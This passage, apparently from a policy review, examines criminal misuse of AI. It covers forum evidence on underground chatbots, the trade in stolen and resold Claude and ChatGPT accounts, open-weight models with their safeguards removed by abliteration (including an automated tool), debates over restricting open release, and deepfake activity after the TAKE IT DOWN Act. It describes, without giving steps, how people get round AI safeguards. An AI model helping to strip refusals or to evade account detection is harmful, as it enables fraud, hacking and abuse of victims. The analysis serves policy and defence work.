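Hughes and colleagues later extended the archive search to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of the new ones. By then many forum users were writing ordinary software with Anthropic's Claude, as programmers in lawful firms were. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results from it without expertise. The workarounds had become more elaborate, and scammers had begun to offer fake access to Claude. Discussion had also increased of phone farms, which are racks of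 mobile phones that make automated accounts look like separate people. Phone farms cost money and take work to run, so restrictions on accounts create expense and work even for people who get past them.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards have a real effect even when people can get round them fairly easily, because the trouble and expense stop casual misuse from growing into a large business, though they do not deter a motivated attacker. In an earlier study of 160 forum threads, which they cite, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette also found a lot of talk about bypassing mainstream tools and very little successful use of purpose-built criminal ones.

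The study cannot separate the effect of safeguards from that of weak demand. Most cybercrime uses ready-made scripts that people buy or copy, so a beginner may not need a chatbot. Hughes and colleagues found AI used most in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, where the text itself is too harmless for a safeguard to refuse. The same is true of programming help, because a thief's request for a script to sort emails is one an office worker might also make.

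A decline in discussion of criminal chatbots is hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues saw a similar decline in threads about writing web articles with AI, which they suspect reflects success, since people stop asking questions once a method works. That explanation fits criminal chatbots less well, mainly because so few people reported that they worked. Individual threads are therefore stronger evidence than the graphs. The trends also rest on incomplete counts, because the software that sorted threads into topics left out 43.7% of those on forum boards devoted to AI.

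### Fraud discussion on Dread

Dread is one of the largest English-language discussion forums on Tor. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine of its communities devoted to fraud, covering February 2018 to January 2026. They then searched for 32 expressions related to AI, such as "ChatGPT" and "voice cloning".

Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30%, matched. Mentions rose about twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT, but from a very low level. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude accounted for 968 matches and criminal brands such as WormGPT for 109, which fits the Cambridge finding that people prefer mainstream products.

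Sundriyal and colleagues sorted the nine communities by the stage of fraud each one deals with. A single hacking community accounted for 62% of all the AI discussion. The community about attacking banks had three mentions of AI in eight years, and the one about laundering the proceeds had five. Both are small, but they would have had about 19 and 33 mentions if AI came up there as often as in the nine communities overall.

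Fraudsters may use AI without discussing it, because someone who has a chatbot polish an email has no reason to mention it. Dread also does not host sales, and 8.8% of its users wrote nearly half of the content. The study is therefore a good measure of what a small group of active users finds interesting, but a weaker measure of what fraudsters use. It is still evidence against the idea that criminal chatbots had become standard tools for fraud by early 2026.

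### Stolen and shared accounts

Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in accounts on mainstream chatbots, partly because users kept hitting their usage limits and wanted cheap premium access. Rapid7 considers stolen AI accounts an overlooked criminal market. For many customers, a cheap login to a leading model is a better purchase than a criminal chatbot, because the leading model would not refuse most of their requests.

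*Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) describes a study by Okta, which sells login security. Thieves get hold of accounts in several ways, most often with malware that copies session tokens, the small files that keep a person logged in to a website. Whoever holds a valid token can enter the account without a password or a second security check. The same malware collects API keys, the codes that let a program use a model and charge the key's owner. Okta examined data posted on Telegram from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and found thousands of tokens that still worked but only a few dozen API keys. Many of the tokens were for Google, Microsoft or Amazon accounts that also open other services, so there were fewer AI accounts than tokens.

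Some of the harm falls on ordinary users. Arntz (2026) reports in *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense*, published by the antivirus company Malwarebytes, that Anthropic warned of thieves using stolen sessions to consume usage on other people's Claude accounts.

Other sellers abuse free offers. A service called Poison Claude apparently collected promotional credits from Amazon's cloud business and used them to sell cheap access to Anthropic's models. A mistake in its setup let Okta observe almost 900 active users. Okta saw discounts of 70–90% across the trade.

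Google, which sells both AI models and security services, reported that hackers sell access to AI models on the dark web at discounts of up to 97%, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider closes the account.

Much of the leakage of AI access has nothing to do with crime in the usual sense. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to AI products so that other programs can use it, 93% of them created in 2026. Of the 62 AI services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 forbid at least one of the practices involved. Many users of these projects probably want to avoid paying, but fraudsters can use the same channels.

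Fraud is common in this trade too. *Код вне доступа* (Белый, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reports that Russians were overpaying for fake Claude accounts that might not work. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a more careful study, examines 17 unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Academic researchers had used these resellers in 187 papers, often because the official service was expensive or unavailable in their country. Individuals with no clear identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the study ended.

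Zhang and colleagues tested three popular resellers in detail. Of the 24 reseller connections they checked, 11 gave answers that didn't match the known style of the advertised model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The method can't prove that a seller swapped in a cheaper model, but the drop means that customers weren't getting what they had paid for. These customers were scientists, some of whom study language models, so if they failed to notice, ordinary criminals probably would too.

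### How safeguards follow a leaked account

A person who buys a stolen Claude or ChatGPT account is still subject to the provider's safeguards. The model refuses the same requests, and the provider can still detect misuse and close the account. When a provider improves its safeguards, the change also affects many of the underground seller's customers. Legal pressure on lawful companies could therefore make some illegally sold tools less useful for crime, an effect that simple theories of displacement to illegal markets leave out.

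Resale removes some of the protection. The provider's records point to the victim of the theft, so the police may find the wrong person. Buyers in countries that the provider does not serve gain access. The reseller may also connect the customer to a different model. Zhang and colleagues found that some resellers' connections scored well below the official service on the harmfulness of their answers, while others scored nearly twice as high.

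A customer who moves from an official account to a stolen one can do roughly the same things as before, so in the net-harm test r, the ratio of harm after switching to harm before, should be close to 1. It may be somewhat higher if the false identity makes the customer bolder, and lower if the seller cheats.

### Underground prices as a gauge of safeguards

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the prices of underground services could be used to measure how well safeguards work. Their example is the sale of fake nudes. In 2023 a forum user offered to undress any woman in a photograph for $1 a picture, or $75 for 90. Hardly anyone would pay for this if every mainstream image generator did it on request, and stronger safeguards should push the price up. Hughes and colleagues did not track prices over time, but the nudifier sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied in 2026 still charged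 as little as $1 a picture. Two advertisements from different markets are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that the service had become harder to supply.

That result also shows that a tool's price can only measure the safeguards its seller has to get past. Nudifiers probably run on free models, so the safeguards of companies such as OpenAI hardly affect their costs.

The advertised price of a stolen account can mislead, and the price per day of working access is more useful. Suppose an account costs $6 and lasts three days before the provider closes it. A month of access then takes ten accounts, which cost $60. If one seller in four sends nothing, the customer has to place about 13 orders to get ten working accounts, and the cost rises to $80. If the provider then gets better at spotting stolen accounts and closes them in half the time, the customer needs 20 working accounts and the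 cost rises to $160, although each account still sells for $6.

Even this measures how well a provider detects theft, and gives little evidence of whether its model refuses harmful requests. To measure refusals, one could compare the price of ordinary stolen access with that of a service that gets harmful answers from the same model. If the two cost $6 and $30 for the same period, customers are paying $24 for the removal of safeguards. The gap should be close to zero if the safeguards are useless, and should widen as they improve, until nobody can supply a working service and only fakes remain on sale.

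Free uncensored models also limit what buyers will pay, and demand can fall because criminals lose interest. Rapid7 warns that prices fluctuate because of takedowns, fraud and rebranding, and says that the most professional services can cost thousands of dollars. A falling price could therefore mean weaker safeguards, more theft or less demand. Anyone using prices as a gauge would need to buy the services regularly and test them, as Lin and colleagues did, because some advertised products do not exist.

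### What the forums miss

Anyone can join most of the forums in these studies, so professional gangs and government hackers have little reason to discuss their methods there. Some criminals have moved to Telegram, Discord or private groups. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a really useful tool would soon have produced a visible trade in copies, guides and support, as earlier criminal tools did. Up to July 2026 they found no serious hacking tools with built-in language models for sale.

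Criminals may now be offering the kind of tool that Hughes and colleagues expected to see if AI were changing the business. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Bitsight, which sells cyber-risk ratings, found criminal forums offering an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys. Bitsight also saw a 67% increase in underground discussion of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. That increase doesn't measure attacks, and Bitsight has a commercial interest in the threat. Because the tool depends on stolen keys, providers could cut off its supply by finding and cancelling them.

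AI companies can see misuse by people who never post on a forum. 龙 reports in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* that Anthropic's latest quarterly review of misuse found attempts to use Claude maliciously in more than 20 countries. Unlike forum studies, company reports cover professionals as well as amateurs, but they rely on data that outsiders cannot check.

The older results are also becoming outdated quickly. In 2023, none of the 22 programs that Lin and colleagues tested against real flaws worked. By October 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro could do most of the exploit tasks in its maker's test. The two tests were different, but an underground seller who could offer only clumsy phishing emails in 2023 can now sell a far stronger model under the same brand name without improving anything themselves.

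## Open-weight models with their safeguards removed

Underground sellers can upgrade their products cheaply because companies such as Moonshot publish models for anyone to download. Hobbyists remove the safeguards from many of these models and share the modified versions for free, so someone who can install one doesn't need a criminal chatbot or a stolen account. The size and quality of this free supply limit what legal pressure on hosted services can achieve.

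### Two counts of uncensored models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted 11,598 uncensored text models on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models, as of July 2025. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 11,635 there between January 2024 and early March 2026, made up of 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies. The totals are almost equal only by coincidence, because the two studies cover different periods and define uncensored models differently.

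*Consiglieres in the Shadow* gathered 17,104 models, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and trained a classifier to use the links between them. A model is probably uncensored if it descends from an uncensored one or if its maker trained it on a collection of toxic text, even if its page doesn't mention this. The classifier was right about 99% of the time on 2,436 models that the researchers had already labelled. That test was fairly easy, since the labelled models were either openly described as uncensored or came from organisations that described their safety work. The classifier probably made more errors on less obvious cases. It wrongly flagged a small Meta model with safeguards because the model's page warned about unpredictable answers.

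10a Labs had GPT-5 sort 17,727 search results into originals, compressed copies, merged models, datasets and irrelevant pages. It did not check a sample by hand or measure how often GPT-5 was wrong. The company works in AI security, so it has a commercial interest in the threat looking large.

| | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
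| Candidates examined | 17,104 | 17,727 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Other uncensored models | 2,951 | 3,471 originals and 547 merged models |
| Includes models that never had safeguards | Yes | No |

The last row explains part of the disagreement. The most popular model in the earlier count, with almost 20 million downloads, is an unaltered base model from the French company Mistral. 10a Labs counted only models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Its average of about 89 originals a month before November 2025 implies roughly 1,600 by July 2025, compared with 2,951 in the earlier study. The gap must come from models from 2022 and 2023, merged models, models that never had safeguards, and classification errors, but neither study gives the figures needed to separate them.

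Neither total is a good measure of how easily a person can misuse AI, because a user needs only one suitable model. Use is also very uneven, and only about 8% of the models in the earlier study had more than 10,000 downloads. Judging by their own descriptions, most of the models were not aimed at crime in the usual sense, with 3,446 offering sexual role-play and only 413 offering help with hacking.

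### Why copies outlast the original

Most of the entries in both counts are compressed copies. Compression stores a model's parameters less precisely, so the model takes up less memory and can run on an ordinary computer. 10a Labs found that the people who alter models are mostly not the people who compress them. At least 1,055 accounts had published altered models, and only 24% of those had also published compressed copies.

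The work of altering models is spread across many accounts, 61% of which had published just one model. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of all the copies. The largest of the three takes requests from the public and has partly automated its copying. Its owners do not seem to coordinate with the people who alter the models, because they can download any altered model that is published.

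On average, each original has 2.4 compressed copies, often under another account or on another site. Deleting the original leaves these in place. Suppose that moderators find and remove any given page with a probability of 80%. A model with one page then has a 20% chance of surviving. One account's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, and a model with ten pages would have an 89% chance that at least one survived. (This assumes that moderators treat each page separately.)

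A hosting site could find more of these models by searching for whole families. Many copies are labeled with the model they came from, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* used these links to find them. Uploaders could omit the label, but that would also make their copies harder for users to find. The search would still miss copies on other sites, and a third of the uncensored models in that study had also spread to five other platforms.

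One of the three big copying accounts, which had published 936 copies (11% of the total), disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says that copies of the models persist elsewhere, so a large account can disappear without ending the supply. But 10a Labs gives no figures on how many copies remain or whether people downloaded them less often afterwards, so it is unclear how much harder the models became to find.

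10a Labs calls copying the narrowest point in the supply chain. If the three copying accounts closed and nobody replaced them, the average would fall from 2.4 copies per original to about 1.1. But the work is routine, and other people already run automated copying services, one of which would soon copy any popular model. Uncensored models are only a small part of what one of the three accounts converts, so closing it would mostly affect lawful users.

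### Automation and ease of installation

Removing a model's safeguards took some technical knowledge until November 2025, when a free program that automated the job was released. Monthly output of original models with their safeguards removed then rose from about 89 to about 338, and the number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. 10a Labs counted these models over 26 months, and about 44% of them appeared in the last four and a half months.

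The program probably did not cause all of this increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. People seem to have made the rest, around 155 a month, in other ways, and that is still well above the earlier 89. Some of the 155 may also have come from the program, since 21% of originals carry no information about how their makers altered them. A steady flow of better base models would also have given hobbyists more to work on.

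More uncensored models did not lead directly to more software that used them. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, and found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to 140–188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, several months before the automated program came out, and coincided with the growth of a service that lets people install a model with one command. About 43% of the applications mention this service in their instructions, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the service making it available by default.

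The timing fits the idea that ease of installation matters more than the number of models, but it is only a correlation. AI coding tools also made small applications much easier to write in 2025, so applications that use ordinary models may have multiplied just as fast, which 10a Labs did not check.

If the explanation is right, making these models harder to use is a better form of control than trying to eliminate them. Popular installation services are run by identifiable companies that can remove a listing in a day, but nobody can remove every copy of a file. Without the listing, users would have to do some of the service's work themselves, such as finding a version that suits their computer, and casual users are the most likely to give up at that stage.

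Delisting would have less effect on people who rely on somebody else's application. 10a Labs found 110 applications with links to Telegram, some of which let people chat with an uncensored model without installing anything. Even if delisting discouraged nine out of ten developers, the tenth could still serve the customers of all ten.

### How many of the applications are malicious

10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the rest ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Only nine were dedicated malware generators.

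*Consiglieres in the Shadow* reached a much lower figure. Two security professionals spent seven days reading the code and descriptions of candidate projects, and agreed on 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these (6%) to be malicious, all 14 for sexual role-play or storytelling, and thought most of the others had benign purposes. Human reviewers are more reliable than a single unchecked pass by a language model, but these two looked at an earlier and smaller set, and malicious projects may have become more common since. The true share today could plausibly be anywhere between the two figures.

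Few of these projects seem to be popular. GitHub users can bookmark projects they like with a star, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. Stars are a weak measure of use, since a criminal might use a tool without starring it, but the low count suggests that most of the projects are personal experiments.

### How capable the altered models are

The best open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones in late 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a general index of ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have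 reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary with the kind of test. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own general index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model it had tested, matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks and one almost seven months older on long simulated attacks. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, found a bigger difference in lag between public tests, whose questions anyone can see, and private ones.

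| Test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General index, Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| General index, Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking tasks, AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

Developers can train on material that resembles public tests, which may explain why open models do better on them. The longer lags are probably a better guide to how open models perform on unfamiliar work, though the benchmark comparison may be older than the others.

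The models that people usually alter are much weaker than the leaders in these rankings. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the altered models had between three and eight billion parameters, a size that runs on a good laptop. When compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, a model with eight billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes. Ergo, which has about 1.1 trillion parameters, would take up about 550 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. This helps to explain why the forum users whom Hughes and colleagues studied found models on their own computers slow and much less capable than Claude or ChatGPT.

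*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, who can afford to run and modify them. But a group that modifies a large model can also let others use it over the internet, and running such a service is not necessarily expensive. AISI estimated that one attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for a closed model. Such a service needs servers and customers, so it is easier to find and shut down than a model stored on a laptop.

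Removing a model's refusals often worsens its performance. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to make a 20-billion-parameter model for soldiers stop refusing legitimate military questions. Getting it to answer 93% of them reduced its performance by an average of 14% on military tasks and 5.6% on general ones. Its score on a truthfulness test fell by up to 21.8%, but its score on a school mathematics test did not fall significantly.

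*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), whose title uses a common name for removing refusals, tested for side effects in another way. It gave two models and their altered versions a series of economic decisions that the originals never refused to make, so any difference between the versions had to be a side effect. The altered versions made measurably different decisions. One became less confident than its original, and the other became more confident. These studies together cover three base models, and newer methods might do less damage, but the results suggest that an uncensored model is usually somewhat less reliable than the model it came from.

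An uncensored model may still refuse. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* tested a sample of 84 uncensored models on 55 harmful requests, and they answered 69% without using a known refusal phrase, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. Two language models also scored the uncensored models' answers as far more harmful.

A fraudster who wants a fluent email loses little from these defects, since a small model can write one, so r in the net-harm test should be close to 1 for this kind of user. A would-be hacker loses more by moving from a leading closed model to a small altered one. But hackers may not need to alter the largest open models, since those models' safeguards hardly impeded AISI's hacking tests. For hacking, releasing a capable open model therefore matters more than later removing its safeguards.

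### The dispute over restricting open release

If a published model can't be recalled, governments could try to stop companies from publishing the most capable ones. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that such restrictions may backfire unless people have a supervised alternative. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects users to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, where nobody can observe misuse. Poorer countries would lose most, because only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the chips AI needs, whereas a downloaded model can run on a local server.

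Gomes supports the prediction with several examples of displacement. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but none measures what happens when a developer withholds a model. Smugglers move chips that already exist, whereas people can get weights a company never published only if someone steals them, though they could use a similar model if a rival published one.

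Gomes accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but argues that displacement may cancel the gain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* instead proposes building controls into AI chips so that authorities could verify how people use computing power. Gomes admits that existing chips would stay in service for years without these controls. The controls would also miss most of the uncensored models that 10a Labs counted, because those are small enough to run on a laptop without a specialised chip.

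The opposing case starts from the fact that a release can't be undone. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar ability without safeguards. On this view, even a restriction that only delayed a release by a few months would have some value. Delay would help much less against fake nudes or scam messages, where there is no flaw to fix and existing models are already good enough.

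Tse and colleagues defend open release in most cases but would restrict the most dangerous models. Their group includes Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, whose support for limits is more notable because it would have to obey them. They propose full release for low-risk models, staged or restricted release for intermediate-risk models, and suspension for any model that crosses a red line, such as helping with biological weapons. They would hold open models to a stricter standard than closed ones with the same ability, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners and then to paying users, and published the weights only after its safety tests.

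Both sides care about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. If a new open model only matches one that is already free, withholding it achieves little, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's rival model. Tse and colleagues use this test too, but warn that small increases can add up. If each of ten successive releases raised the ability of free models by 5%, every developer could truthfully say its own release hardly mattered, but the total increase would be 63%.

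The effect of liability or prohibition on these models depends mainly on coordination between countries. In 10a Labs' data, about 57% of the altered models came from Western base models and 38% from Chinese ones, and new ones have split almost evenly in most of the recent quarters. A law that bound only American companies would probably push hobbyists towards Alibaba's models, which are already the base for 80% of the altered models of Chinese origin.

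American lawmakers are considering measures to promote some AI models and restrict others. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators that month wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

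### Hobbyists, hosting sites and developers

Hobbyists are the hardest people for the law to reach, and most could not pay damages if they were sued. Prosecutors could concentrate on the busiest accounts, but 22 accounts produced only 31% of the originals, and the automated program makes any of them easy to replace. In Europe, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties under the AI Act only if the modification is significant. According to Gomes, removing safeguards takes so little computing power that it does not count as significant.

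People who sell access to uncensored models are easier to reach through legal action. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 52 websites that ran on such models, and 25 of them used at least one model whose licence forbade commercial use. Under existing law, the model's owner could in principle sue such a site for breaking the licence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive also treats a business as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product and then sells it. 10a Labs describes one company that commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known hobbyist and now sells access to it. A company with a public name and paying customers can't easily hide from a lawsuit, but the 73 existing copies of the commissioned model would remain after one.

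Hosting sites are probably the best target for legal pressure. Tse and colleagues see them as the main remaining means of control once a developer has published a model. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Hugging Face generally acts on uncensored models only after users report them, and had labelled just 16.5% of those in the study as unsuitable for some audiences. A legal duty for hosting sites to search for uncensored models would reach far more of them than lawsuits against individuals could.

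Such a duty might also remove much lawful material. Security researchers, novelists and people who dislike needless refusals all use uncensored models, and a site that earns little from any one file has almost no reason to defend it. A host worried about liability might drop the whole category, as DuPont did with implant materials. If other sites stayed open, users could move there, as users of image models did after Civitai's ban.

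Courts have not settled whether the original developers are responsible for what others do to their models. Holding them liable for every altered copy would nearly ban open release, since no known safeguard reliably survives a determined attempt to remove it. A narrower duty could require them to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable protections available, though it does not help when the user supplies the missing information, for example by letting the model search the web.

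Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The clearest one is the moment before publication. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 that would set up a regulator to test advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of these, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released, presumably including open-weight models. Such a licensing system could keep a dangerous new model from becoming the base for thousands of altered copies, but it would not affect the small models already on people's laptops.

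## Sexual deepfakes after the 2025 US law and site closures

Several restrictions on sexual deepfakes came within two weeks in the spring of 2025. On 23 April Civitai, the most active site for sharing image models, tightened its rules. On 28 April Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing such images. A week later MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sharing them, closed. Researchers have since counted posts on other forums and copies of banned models, so the evidence on these restrictions is more direct than for most attempts to restrict AI tools.

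### A ban on publishing

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" online. A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The ban therefore does not cover obvious fakes, even humiliating ones. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the person did not consent and that the publisher intended or caused harm, including psychological harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish a forgery in order to extort or distress someone is a separate crime.

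The Act does not prohibit making a sexual deepfake without sharing it, or supplying the tool used to make one. It could still reduce demand for the tools, because many people make these images to share them. Other laws, such as Minnesota's, target the apps themselves.

The criminal ban took effect when the president signed the Act on 19 May 2025, but platforms had a year to prepare to remove reported images within 48 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). This duty covers sites that mainly carry users' content or that regularly publish intimate images without consent. These sites must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the duty on 19 May 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It soon sent warning letters to 12 nudifier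 companies that seemed to offer victims no way to request removal. In the letters, the FTC treats these companies as publishers, so a nudifier could apparently comply by adding a removal process and keep selling fake nudes.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes community in 2018, so it was itself a product of displacement. It accepted only fakes of celebrities, and customers could pay for custom ones. In May 2025 it announced that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. Press reports suggested a connection with the new law, but nobody has confirmed one. If there was one, the law had its fastest effect by scaring off an intermediary, although it was aimed at people who publish images.

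Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened on other sites after the vote in Congress and the closure. They treated the two as a single event because the events were too close together to separate their effects.

### How a synthetic control works

These forums were growing anyway, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a synthetic control, which combines several forums that the event should not have affected to estimate what would have happened without it.

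Suppose a deepfake forum received 100, 110 and 120 posts in the three weeks before a law passed. One comparison forum received 80, 100 and 120, and another received 120 each week. Their average matches the deepfake forum in all three weeks, although neither does alone. In the week after the law passed, the comparison forums received 140 and 120 posts, so the predicted number for the deepfake forum is 130. If the deepfake forum received 180, the method attributes the extra 50 to the law. With real data, a program calculates how much weight to give each of several dozen forums, and the match before the event is never perfect.

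A gap might also appear by chance. To check, the researchers repeat the analysis for each comparison forum as if the event had hit it. For every forum, they divide the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. A high ratio means the forum followed its control much more closely before the event than after it. If the deepfake forum has the highest ratio of the 27 forums, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037, which is the chance that a forum picked at random would come first.

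The method assumes that the event does not affect the comparison forums and that nothing else affecting only the deepfake forum happens at about the same time.

### Three sites over 48 weeks

The study covers 4chan and two other sites from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025, which leaves about 23 weeks after the event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call the other two Site A and Site B to avoid sending them visitors. On each site, they compared the sections where people share or request deepfakes with sections for other kinds of pornography, so a change that affected the whole site, such as a surge of visitors, should largely cancel out.

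| Site and section | Measure | Weekly gap over control | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
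| Site B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The gap on Site A adds up to about 17,000 extra posts, compared with about 75,000 posts in its deepfake section over the whole study. A contributor counts as newly active after at least two months without posting, so some of the 111 a week were returning contributors.

The two null results on Site B matter because of what its labels mean. Posts clearly rose under "AI-generated", which covers any picture made with AI, including pictures of people who do not exist. "Fakes" is for images altered to look like somebody else, which is much closer to what the Act forbids, and posts under it grew no faster than their control. Posts under "Celebrities" fell below their control by about an eighth of that section's average weekly total, though a gap that size could easily be chance.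 Users choose the labels, so some may have stopped using the incriminating ones.

On 4chan, the request board received about a third more posts than its control, relative to its average week. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts and judged that 86% were requests for deepfakes. Posters often described the people in the photographs as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

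Only ten boards were available for the 4chan comparison, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.100. The study marks the result as significant because it reached this minimum, but it is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April after an incident, and came back three days before the vote. Requests may have built up during the outage more than other kinds of post.

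### Other explanations for the rise

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites without reducing it. The finding that activity did not fall greatly on these three sites is well supported, but the claim that the two events caused the rise is much weaker.

Posts on Site A began to rise above those of its control in mid-March, and the gap was clear by mid-April, when Congress had not finished voting and MrDeepFakes was still open. When the researchers moved the start of the event back to 16 March, the average gap in posts barely changed, from 737 to 763, but the error ratio rose from 79 to 635. This is expected if the rise began in March, because the earlier calculation had counted several weeks of it as part of the baseline.

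The date, 16 March, was the British deadline for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content under the Online Safety Act. Users may have left sites that they expected to become stricter because of the British rules or the American bill already going through Congress. The study cannot tell these causes apart, and it has no data on where the new contributors had posted before.

Better image and video generators would also explain the rise, and this method can't separate their effect from the law's. A new generator makes deepfakes easier to produce but does nothing for a forum that shares ordinary pornography, so the deepfake section would grow relative to its control even if no law had passed. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found a similar pattern the year before, with a large jump in models of celebrities on Civitai in August 2024, the month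 the image generator Flux came out. Alibaba published the Wan 2.1 video model in February 2025, a few weeks before the break on Site A. By early 2026 the Wan family accounted for about two-thirds of the deepfake videos on 4chan's request board, as *From Celebrities to Anyone* reports.

The pattern on Site B fits this explanation better than it fits displacement. People who lost access to MrDeepFakes would have been looking for celebrity fakes, but the growth was in AI pictures generally, and neither "Fakes" nor "Celebrities" grew faster than its control.

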